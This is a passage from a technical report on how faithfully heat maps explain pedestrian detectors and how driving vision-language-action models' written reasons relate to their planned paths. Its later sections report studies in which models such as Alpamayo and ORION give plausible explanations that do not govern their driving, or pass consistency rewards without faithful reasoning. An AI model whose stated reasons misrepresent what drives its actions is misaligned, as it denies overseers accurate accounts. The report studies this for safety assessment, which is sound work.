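All the maps so far explain detections, but people are killed when the system misses them. Some misses are easy to explain. If the software discards the dusk detection because its score of 0.60 is below a threshold of 0.75, the box and score still exist inside the detector. An engineer can explain them as usual, provided the manufacturer logs them before applying the threshold.

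D-RISE can also produce a heat map for a pedestrian that the detector missed. Someone draws a box around the pedestrian by hand, and D-RISE measures how closely the detector's predictions match that box in each masked image. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a missed backpack and found that the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that the network had recognised useful features and that the failure probably came later, for instance when the detector removed overlapping boxes. If a map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the necessary features.

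This reading is risky when the missed pedestrian is in a crowd. The box closest to the missed person may belong to a neighbour, and the map would then partly explain the neighbour's detection. Stretching the colour scale can also make a best score of 0.02 look like strong evidence. The engineer can spot both problems by printing the scores and drawing the matching boxes.

Petsiuk and colleagues argued that gradient methods couldn't explain misses because a miss leaves no detection to start from. *DExT* (2022) avoids this problem by starting from the discarded candidate box nearest to the missed object. In one example, the map highlighted the tank and throttle of a missed motorcycle, whose class score was 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. In another, it covered all of a missed person and part of a boat, though the detector had classified the box as background. The map of a successful detection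 could easily look the same, so the low class score is more informative here than the map.

Other methods search for whatever prevented the detection. BSED, described earlier, gives negative values to pixels that hinder it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, divide the image into 100 patches and reveal them one at a time. At each step they choose the patch that does most to raise

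[best score with only the chosen patches visible] + [1 − best score with those patches hidden]

where each score is again box overlap times confidence. They count a miss as explained if revealing part of the image, in the order given by the map, makes the detector find the object. The patches still hidden at that point are then suspects. In one of their examples, a corkboard behind the object seemed to be responsible.

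Gu and colleagues developed a faster search and compared it with earlier methods on objects missed by Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts.

| Method | Detector runs per everyday object | Everyday objects explained | Rare objects explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Not applicable | 16% | 5% |
| Random masks, as in D-RISE | 5,000 | 27% | 19% |
| Chen and colleagues' search | 10,100 | 41% | 30% |
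| Gu and colleagues' search | 2,160 | 44% | 25% |

Even the best method failed on more than half of the misses. The successes also need checking, because both searches try thousands of altered images and select for the same overlap and confidence used to define success. Some of the detections they recover may be reactions to an odd arrangement of patches. If a search identifies a lamp post as the cause of a missed pedestrian, the engineer should photograph the same scene without the lamp post and check whether the detector finds the pedestrian.

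Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, explain misses without a heat map by finding the component that failed. Their procedure works backwards from the detector's final candidate boxes:

1. If a well-placed box had a high enough score for the right class, the software must have deleted it in favour of a worse-placed box with a higher score.
2. If well-placed boxes scored highly only for a wrong class, the classifier confused two kinds of object.
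3. If no class scored highly enough in any well-placed box, the classifier took the object for background.
4. If no final box was well placed but an earlier proposal was, the step that adjusts boxes moved it away.
5. If no proposal was well placed either, the detector never considered the right area.

They applied this to two detectors that had missed 29% and 33% of the objects in the COCO benchmark. The most common cause was mistaking the object for background, which accounted for about 58% of misses for Faster R-CNN and 78% for RetinaNet. The step that adjusts boxes caused at most 2.5% of misses. On images that a robot fleet recorded underground, the share of misses caused by mistaking objects for background rose to 83% and 95%, so the mix of causes found on a standard benchmark may not apply to the roads where a car will drive.

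This procedure requires access to the detector's intermediate boxes, and Miller and colleagues developed it only for designs that start from a fixed set of candidate boxes. It also can't identify what in the image caused the classifier's error. But it doesn't depend on a choice of mask, fill colour or colour scale, and two engineers with the same log should reach the same answer. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it seems better to start with this procedure and use a heat map afterwards if the classifier is at fault.

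These methods all need someone to mark the missed person, so a car can't use them to notice a miss while driving. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) trains a second network to detect misses. It relies on the observation that when a detector misses a traffic sign, its internal maps usually still respond at the sign's position. *LFA* (2026) trains a similar monitor for automated driving on frames labelled by whether the detector missed any object. Such a monitor could warn the planner of a miss but wouldn't explain it.

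### Finding bugs with heat maps

Heat maps are easiest to justify in debugging, because they can expose faults that nobody had thought to test for, and a wrong map wastes only an afternoon of an engineer's time. Some of these faults matter for driving. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019) examined a network that labels every pixel in street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. It combined heat maps from all the validation images to see which surroundings supported each class, and compared the results with how common those surroundings were. For bicycles, the network relied mostly on the pavement and much less on the road.

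An engineer who saw that result would want to test the network on bicycles in the middle of the road, where a car is most likely to hit a cyclist. But the analysis covered only objects of at least 10,000 pixels. The box around the pedestrian at dusk contains 1,440 pixels, and a network may well depend more on the surroundings when the object is that small.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) found a comparable fault in an image classifier. Inspecting every heat map by eye would have taken too long, so the researchers used a formula to pick out images where the classifier seemed to rely on the wrong area. Some of these suggested that it used motorbikes as evidence of people. The researchers confirmed this with a picture of a motorbike with nobody on it, in which the classifier reported a person. In a car, the same fault could trigger braking for a parked motorbike.

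Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on a fault they had created. They added a coloured marker to a corner of the box around every stop sign and fire hydrant in the training images, then trained YOLOv3 on them. When they later moved the marker, the detector reported a hydrant where there was none, and the heat map highlighted the marker. They concede that they already knew about the fault when they interpreted these maps. But they also averaged the maps for each class in an ordinary detector and noticed that it used the tap to find the sink, a dependence they had not introduced.

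Their average map for "person" was brightest on the upper body. Someone choosing test cases from that map might concentrate on pedestrians whose heads and shoulders are hidden. But *Beyond Overall Accuracy* counted misses directly and found that hiding the lower body made the bigger difference. The two studies used different detectors and images, and people with hidden legs may be hard to detect for other reasons too. The average map also included only people the detector had found, so it couldn't show what the missed ones had in common.

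## Testing whether an explanation matches the detector

Engineers can test only indirectly whether an explanation is faithful to the detector. They can change the network's weights, the image or the training data and see whether the explanation changes as it should. They can also measure whether the explanation helps people predict what the detector will do. Interpretable models need these tests too. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, note that researchers have often designed models to explain themselves, but others later found the explanations unfaithful.

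### Randomising the weights

A detector's weights hold what it has learned, so a heat map that explains the detector should change when an engineer replaces those weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the last layer of an image classifier, then the last two, and so on until they had randomised every layer, making a new map at each step.

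The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided Backpropagation, which traces a score back to the pixels and drops negative values along the way, gave almost the same map with either set of weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. In the invented example of the pedestrian at dusk, such a map would outline the head and coat regardless of what the detector relied on.

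Comparing maps by eye can miss a real change. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients while the image fades in from a blank one. In one of its maps, a bird stayed visible after many layers had become random, although the signs, which show whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, no longer matched. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared maps numerically, for example with the rank correlation

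ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of regions and d is the difference between a region's ranks in the two maps. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Suppose the map for the dusk pedestrian ranks the head first, then the torso, the legs and the lamp post. If the order with random weights is torso, head, lamp post, legs, every rank differs by 1 and ρ is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The map has kept much of its order although the network has lost everything it learned, so it fails. If the order is torso, lamp post, head, legs, ρ is 0 and it passes.

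A second version of the test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains the network until it has memorised them. This network's map should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both versions to detectors. For the weight test, they used three detectors and four gradient methods, and made separate maps for the class score and for the position of each side of the box. They also scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map from the random network still looked like an edge detector's output. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two versions of integrated gradients but only 1 with two versions of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps had a checkerboard pattern that persisted with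 random weights. A method that passes on one detector may therefore fail on another.

The study also illustrates why researchers should set the pass mark in advance. According to its results section, every method passed the weight test, while according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0's explanations passed both tests. The weight test used just 15 images.

An accurate map can fail this test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if a picture contains only one object, even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so its map can look like the trained network's map even when both are accurate. When they trained a network on pairs of pictures in which only one picture determined the answer, Guided Backpropagation's map changed as the test requires. Street scenes contain many objects, which should reduce this problem, but a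 tight crop around one pedestrian brings it back.

A bad map can also pass the randomisation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of pure noise get nearly ideal scores on a common measure of similarity, because one noise pattern never resembles another. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes its own low similarity scores as a sign that its maps highlight what the model sees, but the test can't establish that. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than several gradient methods on the randomisation test, but better than them when the highlighted regions were blurred and the effect on the output was measured.

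A reasonable pass mark would be a rank correlation with the original map near 0 after randomising every layer, and near 1 when the engineer regenerates the map for the unchanged detector. The second condition rules out maps that are mostly random sampling noise. D-RISE, the masking method described earlier, should pass the first condition almost automatically, since its map comes directly from the detector's scores. EigenCAM uses the activity of a single layer, so randomising only the layers after that one makes the detector's scores meaningless but leaves EigenCAM's map unchanged.

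### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The deletion test checks whether the highlighted pixels matter to the output. The software ranks the pixels by their values in the heat map, removes the highest-ranked ones in steps, and runs the detector after each step. If the map is right, the detector's score should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve of scores, and a map with a smaller area counts as more faithful.

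For a detector, the software must also check that it is still scoring the same object. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) give the example of two people beside a robot arm. Removing the pixels that matter for one person leaves the other in view, so the highest "human" score in the image stays high and the test wrongly gives a good map a poor result. Their version of the test, D-Deletion, counts only boxes that overlap the original one by more than a set amount.

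Suppose the dusk detection scores 0.60 on the full image, 0.30 with 25% of the pixels removed and 0.10 with 50% removed. Joining these points with straight lines and dividing by the range gives

area = [0.25 × (0.60 + 0.30)/2 + 0.25 × (0.30 + 0.10)/2] / 0.50 = 0.325

A second pedestrian's detection score is a third as high and falls in the same proportions, from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.033, giving an area of 0.108. The two maps identify the important pixels equally well, but the second looks three times as faithful because its score started lower.

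Dividing each area by its starting score removes the difference, since both become 0.54. But this is unreliable for very weak detections. If a score starts at 0.02, rises to 0.03 by chance and then falls to 0.01, the result is 1.13, which is worse than if the score had not changed. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which explains models that describe images in words, rescales its scores between the output for the original image and the output for a blank one, but that doesn't help much either when the two outputs are nearly equal.

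A better pass mark is to beat a random order of deletion on the same image. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) includes such a control, which deletes the same amount of content at random. If random deletion lowers the dusk detection's score from 0.60 to 0.50 to 0.30, its area is 0.475, and the map's area of 0.325 is 32% lower. If the scores for the more weakly detected pedestrian fall in the same proportions, the map's area is also 32% lower. The engineer should delete blocks of the same size and shape in both the map's order and the random order, since deleting scattered pixels affects an image differently from deleting one solid patch.

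Strong detections can also distort the deletion measure, because a score very close to its maximum can stay there even after some of the evidence is removed. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) found that such saturated scores confounded the measure for detectors of faked images, and replaced it with one based on ranking regions.

### Black pixels, noise and repainted streets

The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to more than 15 explanation methods and over 2,000 images, and found that which methods scored best depended on the replacement. It proved that this happens even for a simple weighted sum.

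Suppose a detector's score is 2 × coat brightness + 1 × wall brightness, with the coat at 0.1 and the wall at 0.6. Blacking out the wall lowers the score by 0.6, while blacking out the coat lowers it by only 0.2, so the best map for this test ranks the wall first. If the engineer instead adds the same amount of noise to each, the noise on the coat changes the score twice as much as the noise on the wall, so the best map ranks the coat first. Both maps describe the model correctly, but the first shows what contributes most to the current score and the second shows what the score is most sensitive to.

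None of the ordinary fills that Picard and colleagues tried for deleted regions both removed the information well and kept the image similar to the network's training images. Black removes a lot of information but produces strange images. Software that repaints the gap realistically can put the evidence back. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the software replaces the deleted snow with more snow. On a street, it might redraw the lamp post. Picard and colleagues propose a fill designed for each network, an image that produces almost no activity just before the last layer. This fill did better on both counts, but not perfectly.

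A reverse test, which starts from an empty image and adds the highlighted pixels back, gives steadier rankings. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images far from the network's training data, so the steadier rankings aren't reassuring. ROAR avoids this problem by retraining the network on the altered images after each deletion, but it then tests a different network from the one in the car.

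For detectors built on transformers, masking a patch's attention may be a cleaner way to hide it than painting over its pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recommends this method for transformers. No other patch then receives information from the hidden one, and the engineer doesn't have to choose a fill colour.

### An audit on two driving datasets

Florez-Zela found the confusion between faithfulness and strength in real pedestrian detections. The October 2026 audit used YOLOv8s, a small general-purpose detector, on images from two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. It took 300 detected pedestrians from each dataset, 100 from each third of the confidence range, and fixed the boundaries between the thirds before making any heat maps. It then blacked out pixels in a crop around each pedestrian in 25 steps, scoring each step as box overlap times confidence.

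For D-RISE, the average area rose with confidence:

| Confidence group | PIE | JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Middle | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| High | 0.200 | 0.161 |

The table could mostly reflect the pattern in the worked example, where weaker detections got smaller areas whatever the quality of the map. The area was closely tied to the crop's score before any deletion, with a rank correlation of 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall. The correlation was about as strong within the low-confidence groups, at 0.73 and 0.80. Taken at face value, the table would mean that the explanations are most faithful for the pedestrians the detector is least sure about, which a manufacturer could present as good news for safety.

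To control for this, Florez-Zela compared the two datasets only among pedestrians with similar starting scores. The gaps below are the average area in PIE minus the average in JAAD, so a positive number means the explanations look less faithful in PIE.

| Starting score | Pedestrians (PIE / JAAD) | D-RISE gap | EigenCAM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 30 / 76 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 47 / 40 | 0.034 | −0.003 |
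| 0.4 to 0.6 | 69 / 61 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 122 / 81 | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 32 / 42 | 0.011 | −0.008 |

The three middle gaps for D-RISE, 0.034 to 0.048, were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They were roughly 7% to 11% of the average starting score in each group. In the group from 0.6 to 0.8, a randomly chosen PIE pedestrian would have a larger area than a randomly chosen JAAD pedestrian about 70% of the time. The gaps kept the same direction when Florez-Zela divided each area by its starting score. Wider score groups led to the same conclusion, except among the weakest detections.

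None of EigenCAM's gaps were significant after the correction, but this doesn't show that EigenCAM is equally faithful on both datasets. Its results varied much more between pedestrians, and one of its gaps is larger than any of D-RISE's. EigenCAM's areas also rose with the starting score (correlation 0.74), so the problem seems to lie in the deletion test rather than in D-RISE.

EigenCAM did much worse than D-RISE overall, with an average area of 0.350 compared with 0.112. Some of this difference may arise because D-RISE and the deletion test both used black fill. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier criticism that deletion tests favour methods that use the same fill internally. Repeating the audit with grey or blurred pixels would show how much of D-RISE's lead remains.

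It's also unclear whether the gap between datasets reflects the quality of the explanations. Pedestrians in PIE might be easier to recognise from several separate parts, so that the detector can still find them by their legs after their heads are blacked out. Their scores would then fall more slowly even if every map were perfect. Results for deleting pixels in a random order would help to separate these possibilities, but the audit doesn't report any. Blacking out pixels could also affect the two datasets differently if one has darker images.

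Florez-Zela acknowledges that the audit covers only one detector and two explanation methods, and that pedestrian size, occlusion and lighting may still affect the comparison. The audit also includes only pedestrians the detector found. The largest share of pixels removed is 50% in the text but 30% in the table of settings. The area depends on this maximum, so the discrepancy needs to be resolved before anyone repeats the audit.

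The practical advice holds up despite these limits. Florez-Zela recommends validating explanations separately for each set of conditions in which the car will operate, and controlling for detection strength. An average over all detections could look good because it includes many weak ones.

### Planting a false cue

Engineers can know the right explanation in advance if they deliberately teach a network a mistake. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray from one age group. A network trained on these images could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. The researchers also tried a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

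They first checked whether each network had learned the mistake by adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal only if fewer than 10% did. This step matters because an explanation that ignores the cue is correct if the network ignores it too.

They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their scale, two random images score close to 0 and anything above 0.75 is very similar. The results for photographs of dogs were:

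| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, as the first column shows. When the network didn't use it, three of them highlighted it almost as strongly, and the plain gradient did so slightly more strongly. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore couldn't tell whether the network was faulty. The methods did even worse with the blurred background, where they couldn't reliably reveal a cue that the network was using.

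A manufacturer could run the same test by adding a visual cue, such as a small sticker or a faint pattern of sensor grain, to the pedestrians in some training images. It would train one detector on these images and another on clean ones, then make heat maps for both. The explanation method passes if it highlights the cue for the first detector and not for the second. The test should include at least one cue that is hard to see, because a faulty detector in a real car is more likely to have learned something like grain than a bright sticker.

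The person reading the maps shouldn't know what to look for. Petsiuk and colleagues did know when they tested D-RISE with planted markers. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who hadn't been warned about possible false cues, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Even among those who had been warned, only the group shown scores for named concepts instead of a heat map rejected it, with a median of 2.

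*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. A manufacturer could use such a comparison to choose a method before relying on it.

The main weakness of planted cues is that they test the explanation method on a specially trained detector, not on the one in the car. The production detector may have learned a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant. A method that fails on a visible sticker is unlikely to do better on a subtler cue, but passing is much weaker evidence that the method will work on the production detector.

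### Asking people to predict the detector

The last check measures whether an explanation teaches people anything about how the model behaves. Colin and colleagues tested this with 1,150 people and an image classifier. Each person saw five images with the classifier's answers, tried to predict its answers on seven new images, and then repeated this twice with different images. Some people also saw heat maps while learning, but nobody saw them during the tests because a map could give away the answer.

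One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps made without the classifier, in case any colourful picture made people pay more attention. An explanation passes if the people who saw it predict better than both comparison groups.

In the first task, the classifier used the image backgrounds to tell huskies from wolves. By the last session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps and 61.4% for those who had seen dummy maps. Several methods also helped in a second task, telling apart two families of leaves.

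The third task was the closest to a safety investigation. A strong classifier had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the images shown. None of the six methods helped people predict its answers. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because heat maps show only which parts of an image affected the classifier's output, and highlighting a fox's ears doesn't help when both species have similar ears.

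Deletion scores were a poor guide to which methods helped people. Some of the methods that did best on the deletion test were among the least useful, so a manufacturer can't substitute one test for the other. A good result in a test with people also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because people, like surrogate models, can predict a detector's output well for the wrong reasons.

Colin and colleagues recruited their participants online, and safety engineers might do better or worse. The tests of CW-Net, the concept layer for a driving planner, included experts and asked them to predict what the car would do. For a pedestrian detector, the manufacturer could show engineers a set of found and missed pedestrians, with and without explanations, then ask them which pedestrians in a new set the detector will miss. Half of the new set should be misses, because otherwise someone who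 always answers "found" would score well on a good detector.

### What an assessor should ask to see

The assessor should first ask what the manufacturer wants the explanation to prove. If it only helped engineers find a bug that they then confirmed and fixed, the fix is the evidence, and the explanation needs little testing. If the manufacturer cites heat maps as evidence that the detector responds to people and not to their surroundings, all four checks are relevant.

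The deletion test is the most useful first test because it can run on the production detector without retraining. The assessor should ask for the full curves as well as the average area under them, the starting score of each detection, the rule for matching boxes and the share of pixels removed. Each curve needs a comparison curve made by removing pixels in random order. The manufacturer should use at least two ways of filling in the removed pixels, including one that the explanation method doesn't use, and report the results separately for dusk, rain and other known triggering conditions.

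For the randomisation test, the assessor needs the production design's similarity scores with all layers randomised, with only the last layers randomised, and for repeated maps of the unchanged detector. For the planted cue, the manufacturer should supply maps from the faulty and clean detectors and say whether the people who read them knew about the cue. Evidence that the maps help people should come from a prediction test that includes missed pedestrians, not from a survey of how much people trust or like the maps.

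The manufacturer should set its pass marks, methods and settings in advance, and state how many pedestrians it left out and why. The assessor should ask for new results whenever an update changes the detector's weights or the car moves to a city with different streets and light.

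## When the driving model explains itself in words

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce a path for the car along with a sentence explaining it, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". A car built this way may have no separate detector output to inspect, so the sentence can be the only readable sign of whether the model took a pedestrian into account. But the model can write a sensible reason and then choose the path without using it.

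### Two routes from the cameras to the path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are a useful example because NVIDIA releases their weights and outside researchers have tested them. As *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains, the model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a reason, and then passes everything to a decoder that produces 64 waypoints, ten for each second ahead. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, express this kind of design as a probability:

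P(path, reason | images) = P(reason | images) · P(path | reason, images)

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo's decoder draws on the model's internal values for the images and the motion history as well as for the text. Because the decoder also uses the images, the car could slow down for a pedestrian the text never mentions, or for a lamp post while the text mentions a pedestrian.

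CW-Net, the concept layer for a driving planner, blocked this second route by calculating its rewards only from the concept scores. Foutter and colleagues set a similar standard for text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right, whatever the images show. A practical car probably shouldn't fully meet this standard, because one sentence can't include all the distances and speeds that a safe path depends on.

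A model's stated reasoning can also have no connection to its driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the path planner in the model OmniDrive doesn't receive the reasoning at all.

### Training the text and the path to agree

NVIDIA uses 700,000 labelled video segments to train Alpamayo to write reasons for its driving decisions. When a car yields to a pedestrian, the label is attached to the moment half a second before the car starts to slow down or move aside. The labeller lists possible causes visible in the two seconds up to that moment, then watches the next six seconds and picks the driving decision from a fixed list. The written reason links the causes to the decision. People label roughly a tenth of the data, and large AI models label the rest.

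This procedure stops a label from citing something that hasn't happened yet. But the labels explain what a car did in a recording, so learning to imitate them makes Alpamayo's reasons plausible, though not necessarily faithful.

NVIDIA then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. For one part of the reward, another AI model grades the reason from 0 to 5 against the label. A second part favours paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the recorded drive. A third part checks whether the path matches the reason. Software converts the path into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and awards 1 if they match in both speed and steering, or 0 if they don't. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved this consistency by 37% and the grades for reasoning by 45%.

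Suppose the model overlooks the hypothetical pedestrian at dusk, writes that the road is clear and keeps its speed. The text and the path agree, so the consistency reward is 1. Foutter and colleagues prove more generally that a model whose path depends on its text will pass such checks, but that a model can also pass them while computing its path some other way.

They also had an annotator compare Alpamayo's output on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the text had stayed the same or got worse. In response, they trained a critic that also checks whether the text fits the images and whether each step follows from the last. A planner trained with this critic responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare, artificially altered scenes.

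NVIDIA's newer models still produce reasons. NVIDIA recommends using those from Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. This would work only if the car's path depends on the stated reasons. NVIDIA reports a score of 0.433 on its reasoning benchmark, but a score for the text doesn't establish that dependence.

Alpamayo 2 Edge is small enough to run in a car. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path, and writes a reason only when one is needed. That saves computing time, but if the model misses a pedestrian, it may well treat the scene as routine driving, and an investigator would then find no text.

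### Good answers without images

A model can also write convincingly about a street without using the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark to test this. It has 20,498 question-answer pairs about 19,200 frames, covering perception, prediction, planning and the explanation of behaviour. Models answer the questions with clean images, with 15 kinds of corrupted images, and with no images.

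*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) notes that the models often gave plausible answers even without proper visual evidence. Part of the reason is that "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of the test's multiple-choice questions about behaviour, so a model that always gave this answer would get that score without any images. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise interprets DriveBench as evidence that models rely heavily on language patterns when the images are poor.

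An assessor should therefore ask for the model's score without images alongside every accuracy figure. DriveBench tests answers to questions, though, and a model could answer badly and still drive well. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) proposed that current training doesn't make the driving plan depend on the reasoning, because models learn shortcuts from their text inputs instead.

### When the sensors get worse

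In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) give the best argument for paying attention to the text anyway. They ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with each of eight disturbances: four levels of sensor noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening. They counted the text as changed if even one word differed from the text produced with clean images.

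The text changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. The average path deviation was 21.8 metres when it changed and 4.1 metres when it didn't. These figures are larger than the distance the car would be off course, because the published formula squares the gaps at all 64 waypoints, adds them up and takes the square root. A steady gap of about 2.7 metres produces a deviation of 21.8 metres, and a steady gap of about half a metre produces 4.1, so the difference is still large.

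Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated a change in the text as an alarm, and any deviation above 5 metres as unsafe. Their "dark" condition, with brightness cut to 40%, is the closest to the dusk example. Converted from percentages to approximate counts, the results were:

| Darkened images | Text changed | Text unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation above 5 m | 655 | 377 |
| Deviation of 5 m or less | 123 | 841 |

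The alarm caught 63.5% of the large deviations and went off in 12.8% of the other scenes. It became less reliable as the images got worse. With faint noise it caught 78.7% with 4.1% false alarms, but with the heaviest noise false alarms rose to 27.1%. The 5-metre limit is quite strict, since a steady gap of about 0.6 metres reaches it, so many of the deviating paths may have been just as good as the originals. Darkness raised the average error against the recorded drive by only 0.05 metres.

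This alarm can work even if the text doesn't cause the path. The same disturbance inside the model may affect both, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational. They found that letting the model write a reason lowered its average path error by 11.8%. That suggests writing helps the model drive, but it doesn't show that the path follows the written reason.

A car on the road has no clean copy of the image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the text from one frame to the next, or training a small classifier to recognise suspicious text, but they haven't validated either method. Comparing frames would also miss an error that was there from the start. If the model never registers the pedestrian at dusk, it may write "the road is clear" in every frame. Priyadershi and Frtunikj observed that the model makes such statements with about the same confidence whether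 the images are clean or corrupted.

### A large deviation with the same explanation

Priyadershi and colleagues used the same number of clips to test the methods they had scored against their 19 criteria. This time they applied seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths, for a total of 77,844 disturbed runs.

In one case, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal when a change in brightness made its path deviate by 32.37 metres. The threshold for the top quarter of deviations was 14.76 metres. The model's text explanation didn't change. SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, ranked the brightness change eighth, mostly behind features describing the shape of the path. An engineer relying on either explanation would have investigated the wrong cause or not investigated at all.

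But Priyadershi and colleagues picked this example from a group defined by its unchanged text, so it can't show how often a problem leaves the text unchanged. Across all 19,461 runs in the top quarter, some part of the text changed in 48.4%, so an alarm based on the text would have missed slightly more than half.

The example is also not quite a fair test of SHAP. Priyadershi and colleagues applied it to a second model that predicted the path deviation. That model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in new clips, so SHAP may have correctly described a poor model. Across comparable cases with unchanged text, SHAP ranked the true disturbance among its top five features 52.9% of the time.

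### Replacing the reason

Replacing the text while keeping the images fixed directly tests whether the text affects the path. Disturbing the images can't settle this, because it can change both the text and the path at once.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber with three models in a driving simulator, as reported in *VLADriveBench*. On an empty road, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's own reason with one about a pedestrian. The distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.35 metres on average. When they kept inserting the false reason as the car drove, the car had travelled 14.9 metres less after 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. Text that called for acceleration lengthened the planned distance by 0.08 metres. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text, which left the planned path exactly the same.

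By contrast, the model ORION's planned path responded to its text but not to the text's meaning. A reason that shortened the path by 0.44 metres still shortened it by 0.43 metres after the researchers shuffled the words at random. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original reason. Yet ORION's text agreed with its driving more often overall than Alpamayo's did, so anyone who only compared text with driving would have judged ORION more faithful.

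The models' explanations also left out some pedestrians. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION's text mentioned them 25% of the time and Alpamayo 1.5's text 76%. When a pedestrian was crossing less than 10 metres away, Alpamayo 1.5's text mentioned them 62% of the time and matched the model's driving only 47% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of this mismatch to timing, since the car had often slowed to a crawl while the text still said to slow down.

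NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real streets, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it. Nguyen and colleagues think this probably weakened its vision and made the text matter more. They therefore treat the measured effects as upper limits.

Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on recordings of real driving. They replaced the text in several ways, measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. The table gives the result as a share of the movement caused by blanking all the cameras.

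| Change to the text | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 7% | under 1% | 26% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 1% | 3% | 17% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 2% | 14% | 4% |
| Negate the decision | 3% | 18% | 1% |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 15% | 19% | 10% |

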